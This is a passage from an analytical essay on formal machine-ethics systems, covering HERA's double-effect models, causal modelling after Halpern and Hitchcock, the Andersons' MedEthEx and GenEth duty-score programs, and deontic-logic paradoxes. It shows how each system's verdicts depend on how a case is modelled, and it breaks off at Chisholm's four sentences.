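In both models, the man dies and the five live if the bystander pushes, and the reverse happens otherwise. But in the second model, the only bad consequence of pushing is `man_dies`, and setting it to false changes nothing for the five, because the body still stops the trolley. The event that causes the rescue, `body_stops`, has a utility of 0. Condition 4 therefore holds, the sum is again 4, and HERA permits the push.

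Merging two events has the opposite effect in the switch case. Suppose a modeller uses one variable for "the trolley runs down the side track and kills the person there", gives it a utility of -1, and writes that the five die unless this happens. The bad event then causes the rescue, so HERA forbids throwing the switch.

| Case | Harm and rescue mechanism in one variable | Harm and rescue mechanism in separate variables |
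|---|---|---|
| Switch | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Footbridge | Forbidden | Permissible |

In this table the verdict depends entirely on the column. HERA gets both cases "right" only if the modeller separates the events in the first case and merges them in the second. This is because the two cases have the same structure when the variables are separate. In one the trolley turns, in the other a body stops it, and in both that event saves five people and kills one. The equations, utilities and intentions match line by line, so no rule that uses only these could permit the switch and forbid the push.

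Rejecting the merged models as inaccurate gives the expected verdict for the switch but not for the footbridge. In the switch case, the five would be saved even if the person on the side track jumped clear, so "the five die unless that person dies" is false. In the footbridge case, a man who somehow survived the collision would still have stopped the trolley, so the merged model is also inaccurate, and the more accurate model permits pushing him.

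In an example from the HERA paper, an overloaded boat will sink unless the crew throws the biggest passenger overboard, which would save the other three. In the paper's equations, the boat sinks if nobody throws him out, and the others die if it sinks. He dies if he is thrown out or if the boat sinks, and his death causes nothing else. HERA permits throwing him. Lindner and colleagues explain that the throw is not a but-for cause of his death, because he would have drowned anyway. The verdict would be the same if he would have survived the sinking. His death would then count as a consequence of the throw, but it would still not cause the rescue, because the others are saved by the boat being lighter.

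### The problem of closeness

Philosophers identified this difficulty long before anyone programmed it. They call it the problem of closeness, because some harms are so close to the agent's means that calling them side effects seems evasive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two operations. Traditional defenders of double effect forbid an abortion to save a pregnant woman's life because the doctor intends the fetus's death as a means. They permit a hysterectomy on a pregnant woman with cancer because the doctor only foresees the death. But the doctor performing the abortion could also call the death a side effect, since the death itself does nothing to save the woman.

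One response is to accept the narrow account of intention, on which agents intend only what their plan requires. On this account the second footbridge model is correct, because the bystander needs the man's weight but not his death. But the principle then permits much that it was supposed to forbid, unless some other rule prohibits it.

The opposite response is to count a harm as intended when it is close enough to the means. A modeller could add `man_dies` to the list of intended consequences, which would violate condition 2, but then the modeller, not the program, would be deciding that the death is intended. A less arbitrary way is to give `body_stops` a negative utility, because being hit by a trolley is a harm even to someone who survives it. Condition 4 then fails and HERA forbids the push. But by the same reasoning, HERA would forbid a surgeon from amputating a leg to save the patient's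 life, because losing the leg is a harm and also the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it a misreading of double effect to suppose that causing harm as a means is always wrong, and surgery is one of its examples.

Some philosophers ask instead whether the means *constitutes* the harm or merely causes it. Being blown to pieces, for example, is a way of dying, whereas an illness causes death. HERA could not apply this test without modification, because its equations express only one kind of link between events.

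The philosopher Warren Quinn dropped the requirement that the agent intend the harm. He asks instead whether the victim is harmed because the agent deliberately involves them in something to achieve a goal through that involvement, which he calls direct agency. The man on the bridge is a victim of direct agency because the plan works by using him, but the person on the side track is not, because the plan would work equally well if the track were empty. This distinguishes the two trolley cases without having to decide how close a death is to a collision.

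It also covers cases that defenders of double effect wanted to permit. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others uses his body as a barrier. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else had shoved him onto it, nobody would doubt that this person intended the harm, so it is hard to see why the soldier doesn't intend it too. Quinn can partly accommodate the objection, because he holds only that direct agency needs a greater benefit to justify it, not that it is always wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no clear resolution of the whole debate has emerged.

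### Kant's formula of humanity

HERA's double-effect models cannot express Quinn's distinction, because they contain events but no people. A later version, described in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2017), adds people. It formalizes Kant's requirement that an agent who uses people as means must also treat them as ends. Its models list the persons and the goals of each action, and include a table of which actions and consequences affect which persons, positively or negatively.

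An act treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects that person negatively. For being treated as a means, Bentzen and Lindner offer two readings:

- **Reading 1:** the act, or something it causes, affects the person and is also a cause of one of the agent's goals.
- **Reading 2:** the act, or something it causes, affects the person, whether or not it serves a goal.

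Under either reading, an act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end, but the two give different verdicts on the switch case. Under Reading 1, the death on the side track serves no goal, so the bystander may throw the switch. Under Reading 2, the person there is affected and gains nothing from the goal, so the bystander may not. Bentzen and Lindner leave the choice of reading to the modeller.

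Reading 1 comes close to Quinn's idea. Even with separate variables, it forbids the push in the footbridge case, as expected, provided the table states that the collision affects the man. The collision saves the five, so he is a means, and the goal does not benefit him. If the table states only that his death affects him, Reading 1 permits the push. In the switch case, the verdict depends on whether the table states that turning the trolley affects the person on the side track. Turning it arguably does affect that person, by putting them in danger, and if the modeller enters this, Reading 1 forbids the switch. Reading 2 forbids both acts in all these variants, so it is more stable, but it does not distinguish between the two cases.

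The verdicts are as sensitive to the lists of goals as to the table. In one of the paper's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers because seeing Alice happy will make Celia happy. Everybody benefits, but the program forbids the gift, because Alice is a means to Celia's happiness and not part of Bob's goal. If the modeller adds "Alice is happy" to the goals, the gift becomes permissible, even though the act and its effects are the same.

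In another example, Bob plans to kill himself to escape severe pain. The model lists death as his goal, and because death cannot benefit someone who will no longer exist, the program forbids the act. The paper then changes the example to an amputation with survival as the goal, and the program permits it. But Bob's reason in the story is relief from pain. If a modeller wrote the goal as "the pain is over" and entered it as good for Bob, Bob would count as being treated as an end and the program would permit the suicide. Kant would reasonably object to that entry, since a dead man enjoys no relief, but the program cannot detect the problem.

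### Events in logic programs

Other systems describe a case as a sequence of events and use a logic program to trace the causes. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) aim to keep ethics out of the description entirely. They criticise an earlier trolley program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, whose case description labelled the deaths on the footbridge as intentional killings and those at the switch as unintentional. They object that these labels put the moral answer in the program's input, when the program should derive it.

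In their own program, events have preconditions and physical effects. A train runs from one section of track to the next, and if it meets people there, a crash occurs. A separate layer lists rights, such as the right to stay alive, and marks an event as undesirable if it takes away one of these rights. One of the rules for double effect forbids an action if it causes an undesirable event that in turn prevents another undesirable event. The program permits the switch and forbids the push, which matches most people's judgement.

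This is an improvement, because the same rules and the same description of the tracks cover both cases. The verdict on the push still depends on how the programmers divided up the events. In the program, a single event, `crash`, takes the train off the track and kills the people it hits. The crash is undesirable because it takes away a life, and it prevents the second crash because it stops the train. If the programmers had written an impact that stops the train, followed by a separate event in which the injured man dies, the impact would take away no listed right and the death would prevent nothing, so the rule about means would not apply. They could restore the prohibition by adding a right not to be struck, so the verdict also depends on which rights they list.

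Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues (2022) continue this line of work in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts* and describe a related distortion. Some programs encode "pulling the lever" as an action whose direct effect is a death, so a rule against intrinsically bad acts may treat it like shooting someone. Other programs compare the world before and after the action and attribute every difference to the agent. The agent would then be blamed even if a hitman shot one of the people on the track first. Sarmiento and colleagues recommend encoding the lever so that it directly affects only the trolley's movement, and using a theory of causation to determine what else the agent caused.

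Sarmiento and colleagues also argue that a but-for test is not enough. In one example, a speaker factory and a medicine factory both release waste into a lake, and either release alone would leave a village without drinking water. If both happen at once, neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have been enough. HERA would therefore leave the harm out of the sum for either factory. Sarmiento and colleagues instead build on the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Both factories then count as causes. This is better, but the theory can only use events that somebody has written down, and Sarmiento and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to capturing every relevant subtlety in the formal description.

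### Whether causes survive a closer look

The dependence on variables is a general feature of causal models, not a defect of a few ethics programs. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue that a model's equations are objective because they make testable predictions about what would happen if somebody intervened. The choice of variables is partly subjective, which makes judgements about causes partly subjective too. For example, an engineer may say that the road design caused a car accident, while a sociologist may name the pub where the driver got drunk, and a suitable model can support either answer.

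In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. The but-for test fails to identify Suzy's throw as a cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, developed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, the result must depend on the event in some contingency, meaning after some other variables have been set to chosen values. To avoid counting too many events as causes, the definition also requires that, with the event in place, the result still holds when any of those other variables are no longer held at their chosen values and when any variables on the causal path are set to the values they actually had.

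If the model has only three variables, one for each throw and one for the shattering, both throws count as causes under the definition because nothing in the model distinguishes them. Halpern and Hitchcock then add variables for whose rock hits the intact bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. His rock did not hit, so his throw no longer counts as a cause.

If adding detail to a model can change the answer, adding more might change it back. Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, examines this for additions that don't contradict the existing model. He calls a new model a *conservative extension* of an old one if it has the same external factors, contains all the old variables, and gives each old variable the same value as before under every setting of the other old variables.

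His Theorem 6.1 states that there is an infinite sequence of models M0, M1, M2 and so on, each a conservative extension of the one before, and a context in which A = 1 is a cause of B = 1 in every odd-numbered model but in no even-numbered one. The answer keeps alternating even though each extension leaves everything already known unchanged.

One of the paper's stories shows how this can happen. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee (G = 1), but nobody has poisoned the coffee, and the person survives (V = 1). Halpern gives the equations for M1 and M2 below. M3 and M4 repeat the two steps with a second assassin.

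| Model | New variable | Equation for survival | Is the antidote a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | none | V = 1, whatever G is | No |
| M1 | N1: assassin 1 adds no poison | V = N1 or G | Yes |
| M2 | P1: the antidote neutralises poison 1, so P1 = (not N1) and G | V = N1 or P1 | No |
| M3 | N2: assassin 2 adds no poison | V = (N1 or P1) and (N2 or G) | Yes |
| M4 | P2: the antidote neutralises poison 2, so P2 = (not N2) and G | V = (N1 or P1) and (N2 or P2) | No |

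In M1 the antidote is a cause because survival depends on it under the contingency N1 = 0. In M2 the same contingency fails the second half of the definition. No poison was actually neutralised, and if P1 is reset to its actual value of 0 while N1 = 0, the person dies even with the antidote in the cup. Adding another assassin to the model makes the antidote a cause again, until the matching neutralising reaction is added too.

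Halpern's remedy is to add an ordering of situations by how normal they are, and to consider only contingencies at least as normal as what actually happened. He assumes that the enlarged model *respects the equations* for each new variable, meaning that any situation in which the variable departs from the value its equation gives is not at least as normal as the actual one. Under this assumption, Theorem 6.3 states that if X = x is not a cause of a result in the old model, it isn't a cause in the extension either, unless X = x combines several events and some smaller part of it was already a cause in the old model. A single event has no smaller part, so if it isn't a cause in the old model, it isn't one in the extension (Corollary 6.4). For combinations, the answer can still go from no to yes and back to no as variables are added, as in Halpern's voting example, but it cannot go from yes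 to no and back to yes (Corollary 6.5).

When variables are added to a model, a single event can lose its status as a cause but cannot regain it, provided we assume that whatever the new variables actually did was normal for them. Halpern admits that this makes the assumption strong, but he thinks it is often reasonable in practice, since people usually leave a factor out of a story when it behaved as expected.

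HERA's but-for test is not subject to the alternation. Halpern also proves that a conservative extension preserves every causal statement that mentions only old variables, and "c would not have happened without b" is such a statement. The footbridge verdict can still flip under a conservative extension. If we read `hit` in the merged model as "the body stops the trolley" and add `man_dies := hit`, the extension is conservative and the collision is as much a cause of the rescue as before. The verdict changes because the -1 has moved from the collision to the death. No theorem about the stability of causes can prevent that, because the rule about means depends on which variable carries the harm as well as on what causes what.

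A program that adopts the Halpern-Pearl definition to handle cases like the polluted lake also inherits the alternation, and needs an ordering of normality to stop it. This is awkward for an ethical reasoner, because Halpern and Hitchcock list social rules and moral judgements, along with statistical frequency and proper functioning, among the things that make a situation normal. They cite experiments in which people with different views on abortion disagreed about what had caused a miscarriage. A program would then need moral opinions to find the causes from which it is supposed to derive a moral verdict. Judgements of intention have a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. Whoever fills in HERA's list of intended consequences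 may therefore already have reached a moral verdict.

### What makes a good model

Halpern and Hitchcock don't conclude that any model is as good as another. They propose several criteria, mostly by showing how a bad choice of variables leads to false or misleading predictions about interventions:

- **Enough variables.** If two events compete to be the cause, the model needs a variable that would differ depending on which of them it was, as with whose rock hits. If further additions stop changing the answer, that is a strong reason to accept the model.
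- **Enough values.** If soldiers obey a major over a sergeant, a variable that records only whether each officer ordered a march cannot represent conflicting orders.
- **Logical independence.** "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" should not be separate variables, since nobody can make the second true and the first false.
- **Separate times.** A forest fire in May that prevents a camping trip and a fire in June that results from one need different variables, or the equations run in a circle.

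Halpern adds that a model should include variables for the mechanism by which a cause works, especially when there may be more than one mechanism. He calls this a heuristic rather than a recipe, and repeats the view that building a good model is more of an art than a science.

These criteria do rule out some manipulation. In another HERA example, a care robot falsely tells Mr. Smith that it will end up in the junkyard unless he exercises. His false belief has a utility of -1 and causes his good health, so HERA forbids the lie. A modeller could try to change this verdict as in the footbridge case, using a neutral variable for "Mr. Smith believes the robot" and a bad one for "Mr. Smith is deceived" that has no effects. HERA would then permit the lie. But nobody can be deceived by a statement without believing it, so the two variables are not independent and the criteria exclude the model.

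The same criterion allows the split in the footbridge case, because a person's body can stop a trolley without the person dying, and people can die without stopping trolleys. The demand for mechanisms also favours the split, as does the demand for correct predictions, since the merged model wrongly implies that the five would die if the man survived the collision. Every criterion that bears on the choice therefore favours the split model, in which HERA permits the push.

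The criteria test whether a model predicts the effects of interventions, and utilities do not predict those effects. A modeller who satisfies all the criteria must still decide whether being hit by a trolley is bad in itself or only because it kills the man. HERA permits the push if only the death is bad, but if the collision is bad too, HERA forbids both the push and the surgeon's amputation.

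## How duty scores and chosen features decide a case

HERA's modeller has to give each event a number for how good or bad it is. The programs of the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson represent a case entirely by such numbers. Somebody scores how far each available action satisfies or violates each of a few duties, and the program compares the lists of scores. It learns the rule for comparing them from ethicists' verdicts on sample cases.

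In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) start from Ross's prima facie duties. Ross offered only intuition for deciding which of two conflicting duties is weightier, and they object that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. Their program, MedEthEx, handles a single dilemma in which a healthcare worker has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has refused it, and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

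### The learned principle

MedEthEx uses three duties from a standard textbook of medical ethics: nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy. Scores run from -2 for a serious violation of a duty to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. When a patient refuses treatment, trying again to change the patient's mind always scores -1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and internal constraints, such as pain, irrational fears or values that will probably change.

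In the cases that the program covers, the two actions have opposite scores on harm and on benefit. With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, there are 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues gave the program the right answer to four of them, plus the same four with the actions swapped as examples of wrong answers. The program then searched for rules that covered all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, a technique called inductive logic programming. It found this principle, where `d` is action A's score on a duty minus action B's:

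```
A is preferable to B if at least one line holds:

1. d(nonmaleficence) >= -4, d(beneficence) >= -4, d(autonomy) >=  3
2. d(nonmaleficence) >= -1, d(beneficence) >= -3, d(autonomy) >= -1
3. d(nonmaleficence) >=  1, d(beneficence) >= -4, d(autonomy) >= -2
4. d(nonmaleficence) >= -4, d(beneficence) >=  3, d(autonomy) >= -2
```

A bound of -4 excludes nothing, because no difference can be lower. In words, the worker should try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence.

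### A refused antibiotic

In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson score the case of a man who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The drug would probably prevent complications, which are unlikely to be severe, and he understands the consequences of refusing.

| | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | -1 | -1 | +2 |
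| Try again | +1 | +1 | -1 |
| Accept minus try again | -2 | -2 | +3 |

The last row satisfies line 1. The reverse comparison gives +2, +2 and -3, which satisfies no line because none allows a deficit of 3 on autonomy. The verdict is therefore to accept.

Suppose the worker doubts that the decision is fully autonomous, and enters +1 instead of +2. The last row becomes -2, -2 and +2, which satisfies no line. Reversing the signs gives +2, +2 and -2, which satisfies line 3, so the worker should try again. The illness, the drug and the man's answer have not changed. One colleague might describe the man as acting on a lifelong faith and another as afraid of offending God. Both could be right, but the second description makes the lower score more likely, since an irrational fear counts as an internal constraint.

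MedEthEx accepts every fully autonomous refusal, however severe the harm. For the others, the principle gives these verdicts:

| Refusal not fully autonomous | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Moving the autonomy score by one step changes the verdict in seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit. Only two of the twelve possible one-step changes in harm change the verdict, and only one of the twelve in benefit does. The verdict is therefore most sensitive to the autonomy score, which depends on a judgment about somebody's state of mind.

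### Before and after the scoring

Once a case is scored, its wording can no longer affect the verdict, because the principle receives only six numbers. A description that says the patient "declined" gets the same verdict as one that says the patient "refused" if the scores are the same. The person who assigns the scores acts as the parser and can produce only 18 logical forms, which are the 18 cases. This is an improvement over the toy program for Ana's promise, which could fail because its parser could assign the wrong predicate to "gave her word".

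But a wording that changes a score by one step can reverse the verdict, and later steps in the program cannot correct the mistake because they don't have the text. Anderson and colleagues also combine an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into a single level, so the scores hide how the scorer weighed these against one another before the program applied the principle.

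MedEthEx reduces the problem by asking the user a fixed series of questions about each duty and calculating the score from the answers. This should make different users' scores more similar. But Anderson and colleagues report no test in which two people scored the same case separately, which is the test that would measure robustness to framing.

### A harm or a lost benefit

Some harm is enough to justify trying again to persuade the patient, but a lost benefit must be large. The verdict can therefore depend on whether a loss counts as a harm or as a lost benefit. In one of the four training cases, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. Anderson and colleagues score dying sooner as a harm and the missed chance of a longer life as a lost benefit, although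 both refer to the same few months.

Whether accepting the patient's refusal harms him depends on the baseline, the course of events that counts as doing nothing to him. If the baseline is life with treatment, accepting his refusal makes him die sooner. If it is the normal course of the disease, chemotherapy offers extra time, and accepting his refusal only means he doesn't get it.

| Baseline | Accept (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Try again | Verdict |
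|---|---|---|---|
| Life with treatment | -1, -1, +1 | +1, +1, -1 | Try again |
| Normal course of the disease | 0, -1, +1 | 0, +1, -1 | Accept |

Another training case has the same scores as the second row. In it, a patient has heard false rumours about a medicine that would only relieve some symptoms of a virus. According to Anderson and colleagues, the right answer in that case is to accept. That verdict can also change if someone counts the unrelieved symptoms as a preventable harm.

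A doctor might also mix the baselines, reasoning that accepting a refusal does nothing and so scores 0 on harm, while trying again may prevent some harm and so scores +1. If the benefit and autonomy scores stay the same, line 2 makes accepting preferable to trying again, and line 3 makes trying again preferable to accepting. The training cases did not prevent this contradiction because the two actions' harm scores mirror each other in every case.

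### Changing the list of duties

MedEthEx's scale for nonmaleficence covers only harm to the patient. If the man who refuses the antibiotic has a contagious infection and shares a home with a newborn, his six scores stay the same and the program's verdict is still to accept his refusal, because none of the existing scales can represent the risk to the baby.

The Andersons' later program, GenEth, starts with no duties and builds its list in a dialogue with an ethicist. *GENETH* describes a session about a machine that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient doesn't comply, the machine either notifies an overseer or does not.

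| What the patient does | Ethicist's verdict | What the ethicist adds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a dose and will be harmed | Notify | Harm |
| Refuses a dose that gives a small benefit | Do not notify | Benefit and autonomy |
| Refuses a dose that gives a considerable benefit | Notify | A wider scale for benefit |
| Doesn't respond at all; the dose gives a small benefit | Notify | Interaction |

At the third and fourth steps, the new case had the same scores as an earlier case with the opposite verdict. GenEth detects such contradictions and asks the ethicist to change a verdict, add a feature or widen a scale. The final principle, again using differences between scores, is:

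```
Prefer A to B if at least one line holds:

1. harm avoided >= 1
2. interaction  >= 1
3. benefit      >= 3
4. harm avoided >= -1, benefit >= -3, autonomy >= -1, interaction >= -1
```

For the silent patient, notifying scores 0 on harm, +1 on benefit, -1 on autonomy and +1 on interaction, and not notifying scores the opposite, so Line 2 favours notifying. Without the interaction score, his scores match those of the patient who refuses a small benefit, and the program does not notify the overseer even though the silent patient may have collapsed.

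GenEth's method gives a usable test of which facts are relevant. A feature belongs on the list if two cases need different verdicts and nothing else separates them. But the method can detect a gap only after an ethicist has entered both cases and judged them differently. If nobody thought of a contagious patient, no contradiction would reveal that the baby was missing from the list. The ethicist also chooses how to fix the gap, so two ethicists who agree on every verdict can finish with different lists.

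A longer list doesn't remove the dependence on scoring either. Anderson and Anderson (2014) use their program GenEth to decide whether a car should take control from its driver. In one case, the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital. Taking control scores -1 on preventing imminent harm to people and leaving the driver in charge scores +1, so under the learned principle the driver stays in charge. Those scores reflect the passenger's need, but speeding also endangers other people on the road. If a scorer thought the two risks cancelled out and entered 0 for both actions, the same principle would have the car take control because of the speeding.

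### Who chooses the facts

Other designers have openly acknowledged how much they decide before the program runs. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, formalize utilitarian, duty-based and double-effect reasoning. In their model, a situation is a list of facts, each with two opposed values, such as "five people are alive" and "five people are dead". The designer marks the facts in each outcome as positive or negative, ranks them, and labels each decision good, neutral or bad.

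Bonnemains and colleagues describe how the designer's own morals can enter each of these choices. Even facts from sensors depend on how people chose and calibrated the sensors and decided to interpret the data. No list of facts can be complete, so somebody picks the ones that seem to matter. Ranking human welfare above goods gives any fact about people priority over any fact about property, whatever the size of either. The duty-based verdict follows directly from the label on the decision, and Bonnemains and colleagues concede that this label is hard to assign, since reporting a criminal to the authorities is not like reporting someone in 1945.

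In their footbridge example, one added fact changes the verdict. When the list includes only the lives of the five and of the man on the bridge, the utilitarian module finds pushing acceptable. They then add "does not become a murderer" as a good result of doing nothing, and suppose that it ranks above saving the five. One of their two methods for comparing sets of facts requires pushing to have a better result for each good result of doing nothing. Under that method, the verdict on pushing becomes "undetermined".

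The baseline matters in their model as well. Doing nothing counts as a decision with its own effects, so it is not a neutral starting point. In another of their examples, a military drone can either block a missile, which would destroy the drone but protect civilians, or destroy the enemy launcher, which would protect an ammunition factory. If the drone blocks the missile, "goal not reached" counts as a negative fact, and if it destroys the launcher, "factory undamaged" counts as a positive one, although both were already true at the start.

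The second entry affects the verdict. Under double effect, the harm to civilians must be proportionate to some good result, and Bonnemains and colleagues assume only that it is proportionate to the safety of the factory. In their analysis, destroying the launcher is therefore acceptable by one method of comparison but not the other. If only changes from the starting point counted, the factory's safety would be excluded, and destroying the launcher would be unacceptable by both methods unless the designer also declared the harm proportionate to reaching the goal.

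### Whether ethicists agree

The Andersons' method depends on verdicts that ethicists share. For MedEthEx, they took the answers from a discussion of similar cases by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, Susan Anderson. They argue that disputes over issues such as abortion distract people from the wide agreement on others, such as the wrongness of slavery, and that years of debate about particular cases have produced consensus in medical ethics. They also expect people to agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Where ethicists do disagree, GenEth can be used to identify whether they differ over the features, their degrees or their relative weight. The Andersons hold that machines should not act in those areas.

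Their main evidence is what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions covering four kinds of dilemma and compared the answers with GenEth's. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. The most disputed kind of dilemma was whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment.

This is decent evidence of agreement about actions, but weaker than the 88% suggests. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without those answers, the rate is 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases. The test also compared only the chosen actions, so it doesn't show whether the five would have scored the cases alike. Anderson and Anderson believe they could raise the figure by rewording the questions to reflect the ethical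 features more pointedly. That is probably true, but it means the ethicists' answers depend partly on how the question describes the case.

Hooker and Kim think machine ethics should not rest on intuitions at all. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details of a situation changed people's intuitions, and argue that professional ethicists do no better than other people. The second claim has weaker support, because the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't test their intuitions directly. They also point out that a machine can't always avoid disputed cases, since making no choice is itself a choice. The Andersons' restriction works for a machine that can hand the case to a person in time, but not for a car about to hit someone.

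They also object that if a company could benefit ten thousand shareholders by having an innocent manager jailed, the violation of the manager's autonomy would have to score -10,001 to outweigh the gain. This misreads the learned principles, which set thresholds for each duty and don't add up scores. But a version of the objection still holds, because someone has to score ten thousand small gains and one ruined life on a scale that ends at 2.

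Their sharpest criticism is that notifying an overseer doesn't violate the patient's autonomy, because it doesn't interfere with anything the patient is trying to do. If they are right, notifying and not notifying should both score 0 on autonomy when a patient refuses a dose that brings a small benefit. The two actions then differ only in benefit, which favours notifying. But under line 4 of GenEth's principle, each action is then preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson treat the principle's answers to new cases as provisional, so an ethicist could fix this by entering the case with a verdict. The scorer would still have to decide whether notifying violates the patient's autonomy before the principle can apply.

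## Which changes of description a logic can absorb

GenEth gives two descriptions of a case the same verdict only if a person gives them the same scores. Some logics guarantee the same verdict for logically equivalent descriptions, because they allow equivalent statements to replace each other. This guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but few pairs of real descriptions are equivalent by logic alone.

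### Substituting equivalent statements

Standard deontic logic is the most widely studied logic of obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, it adds an operator O, "it is obligatory that", to ordinary propositional logic, with two axioms and a rule:

```
K:     O(p -> q) -> (O p -> O q)
NC:    O p -> not O(not p)
Rule:  if p is provable, then O p is provable
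```

An act p is forbidden if O(not p) holds, and permissible if it does not.

Suppose p and q are provably equivalent. Then `p -> q` is provable, so `O(p -> q)` is provable by necessitation, and K gives `O p -> O q`. The same steps starting from `q -> p` give `O q -> O p`, so p is obligatory exactly when q is.

The possible-worlds reading gives the same result. A statement is obligatory if it is true at every acceptable world, meaning every world where people meet all their obligations. Equivalent statements are true at the same worlds, so they have the same moral status.

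If a deontic logic treats logically equivalent statements alike, a parser can write "Ana must not leave without calling an ambulance" as `O(not (leave and not call))` or as `O(not leave or call)`, and the reasoner will return the same verdicts. Reordering conjuncts or adding a double negation makes no difference either. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) builds this guarantee into its Isabelle version of a deontic logic. It identifies a statement with the set of worlds where it is true, so two equivalent statements are the same object.

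Singh treats the circumstances and goal of a maxim in the same way, so a logically equivalent rewording of either cannot change the verdict. Olson's test does not guarantee this, so adding the trivial "jan = jan" could reverse its verdict on a murder.

### From the lever to the killing

"He pulled the lever" and "he killed the man" can describe the same event, but neither logically implies the other, since people can pull levers without killing anyone and kill without pulling levers. Someone has to add the link `pull -> kill` as a background fact, and the verdict depends on how they encode it.

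If the formalizer enters the link between pulling the lever and killing as an axiom, it holds at every world. Then `not kill -> not pull` is provable, and the first half of the proof above turns a ban on killing into a ban on pulling. If the formalizer enters the link only as a fact about the actual world, no ban on pulling follows, because the acceptable worlds may include one where he pulls the lever and nobody dies. The opposite mistake, entering "he pulled the lever" as an axiom, is worse because the statement is then provable, and the rule that makes provable statements obligatory makes pulling the lever obligatory.

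The step that extends the ban from killing to pulling uses a principle called inheritance, by which whatever an obligatory act logically implies is also obligatory. Inheritance can also make a foreseen harm obligatory. Suppose the bystander in the switch case has a duty to save the five, and the formalizer enters as axioms that saving them requires pulling the lever and that pulling it kills the man. Then pulling the lever is obligatory, and so is killing the man. Standard deontic logic therefore cannot express the idea behind double effect, that a person can have a duty to act without having a duty to bring about the harm they foresee.

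A similar problem arises when a description combines facts. If a parser writes "Ana must help the injured cyclist" as `O(help and hurt)`, inheritance gives `O hurt`, which means that the cyclist ought to be injured. Philosophers call this the Good Samaritan paradox. The parser can avoid it by recording the injury as a fact and placing only the help under the operator, but an equally natural way of structuring the sentence leads to the wrong formula.

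### Ross's letter

The best-known objection to inheritance comes from the legal philosopher Alf Ross (not W. D. Ross, who proposed the theory of prima facie duties). Under inheritance, if somebody ought to mail a letter, they also ought to mail it or burn it, because "mail" implies "mail or burn". They could then burn the letter and truthfully say that they had fulfilled an obligation.

Some logicians think it is harmless to derive "John must mail the letter or burn it" from "John must mail the letter". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the defence that the derived statement only sounds odd because nobody who knew the original would assert only the weaker one. This defence mostly works for a program that judges single acts, because burning the letter remains forbidden given the axiom that nobody can mail a burnt letter. But a program that counts fulfilled obligations, or passes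 a derived obligation to another program without its source, could treat burning the letter as partial compliance.

Several repairs remove the paradox by restricting what the formalizer writes. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) uses answer set programming, a style of logic programming, and represents "post" and "burn" as results of mailing. It rejects the rule that mailing leads to burning because nothing in the real world supports it. That is sensible, but it relies on the formalizer to leave the rule out. If a parser included it by mistake, the program would conclude that every mailed letter burns.

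*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) uses a language in which obligations apply only to single statements or other norms, not to combinations with "or". This language cannot express Ross's conclusion. It also cannot express a duty that leaves a choice, such as repaying a loan in cash or by transfer, unless the designer invents a single statement that covers both options.

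A more direct repair drops inheritance and keeps the substitution of equivalents. Neighbourhood semantics does this by giving each world a list of sets of worlds, and counting p as obligatory if the list includes the set of worlds where p is true. Mailing can then be obligatory without "mail or burn" being obligatory. But the ban on killing no longer extends to pulling the lever, because that inference also needs inheritance. A designer who drops inheritance has to state the ban on pulling separately, or find a narrower principle that allows this inference.

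### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a situation in four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

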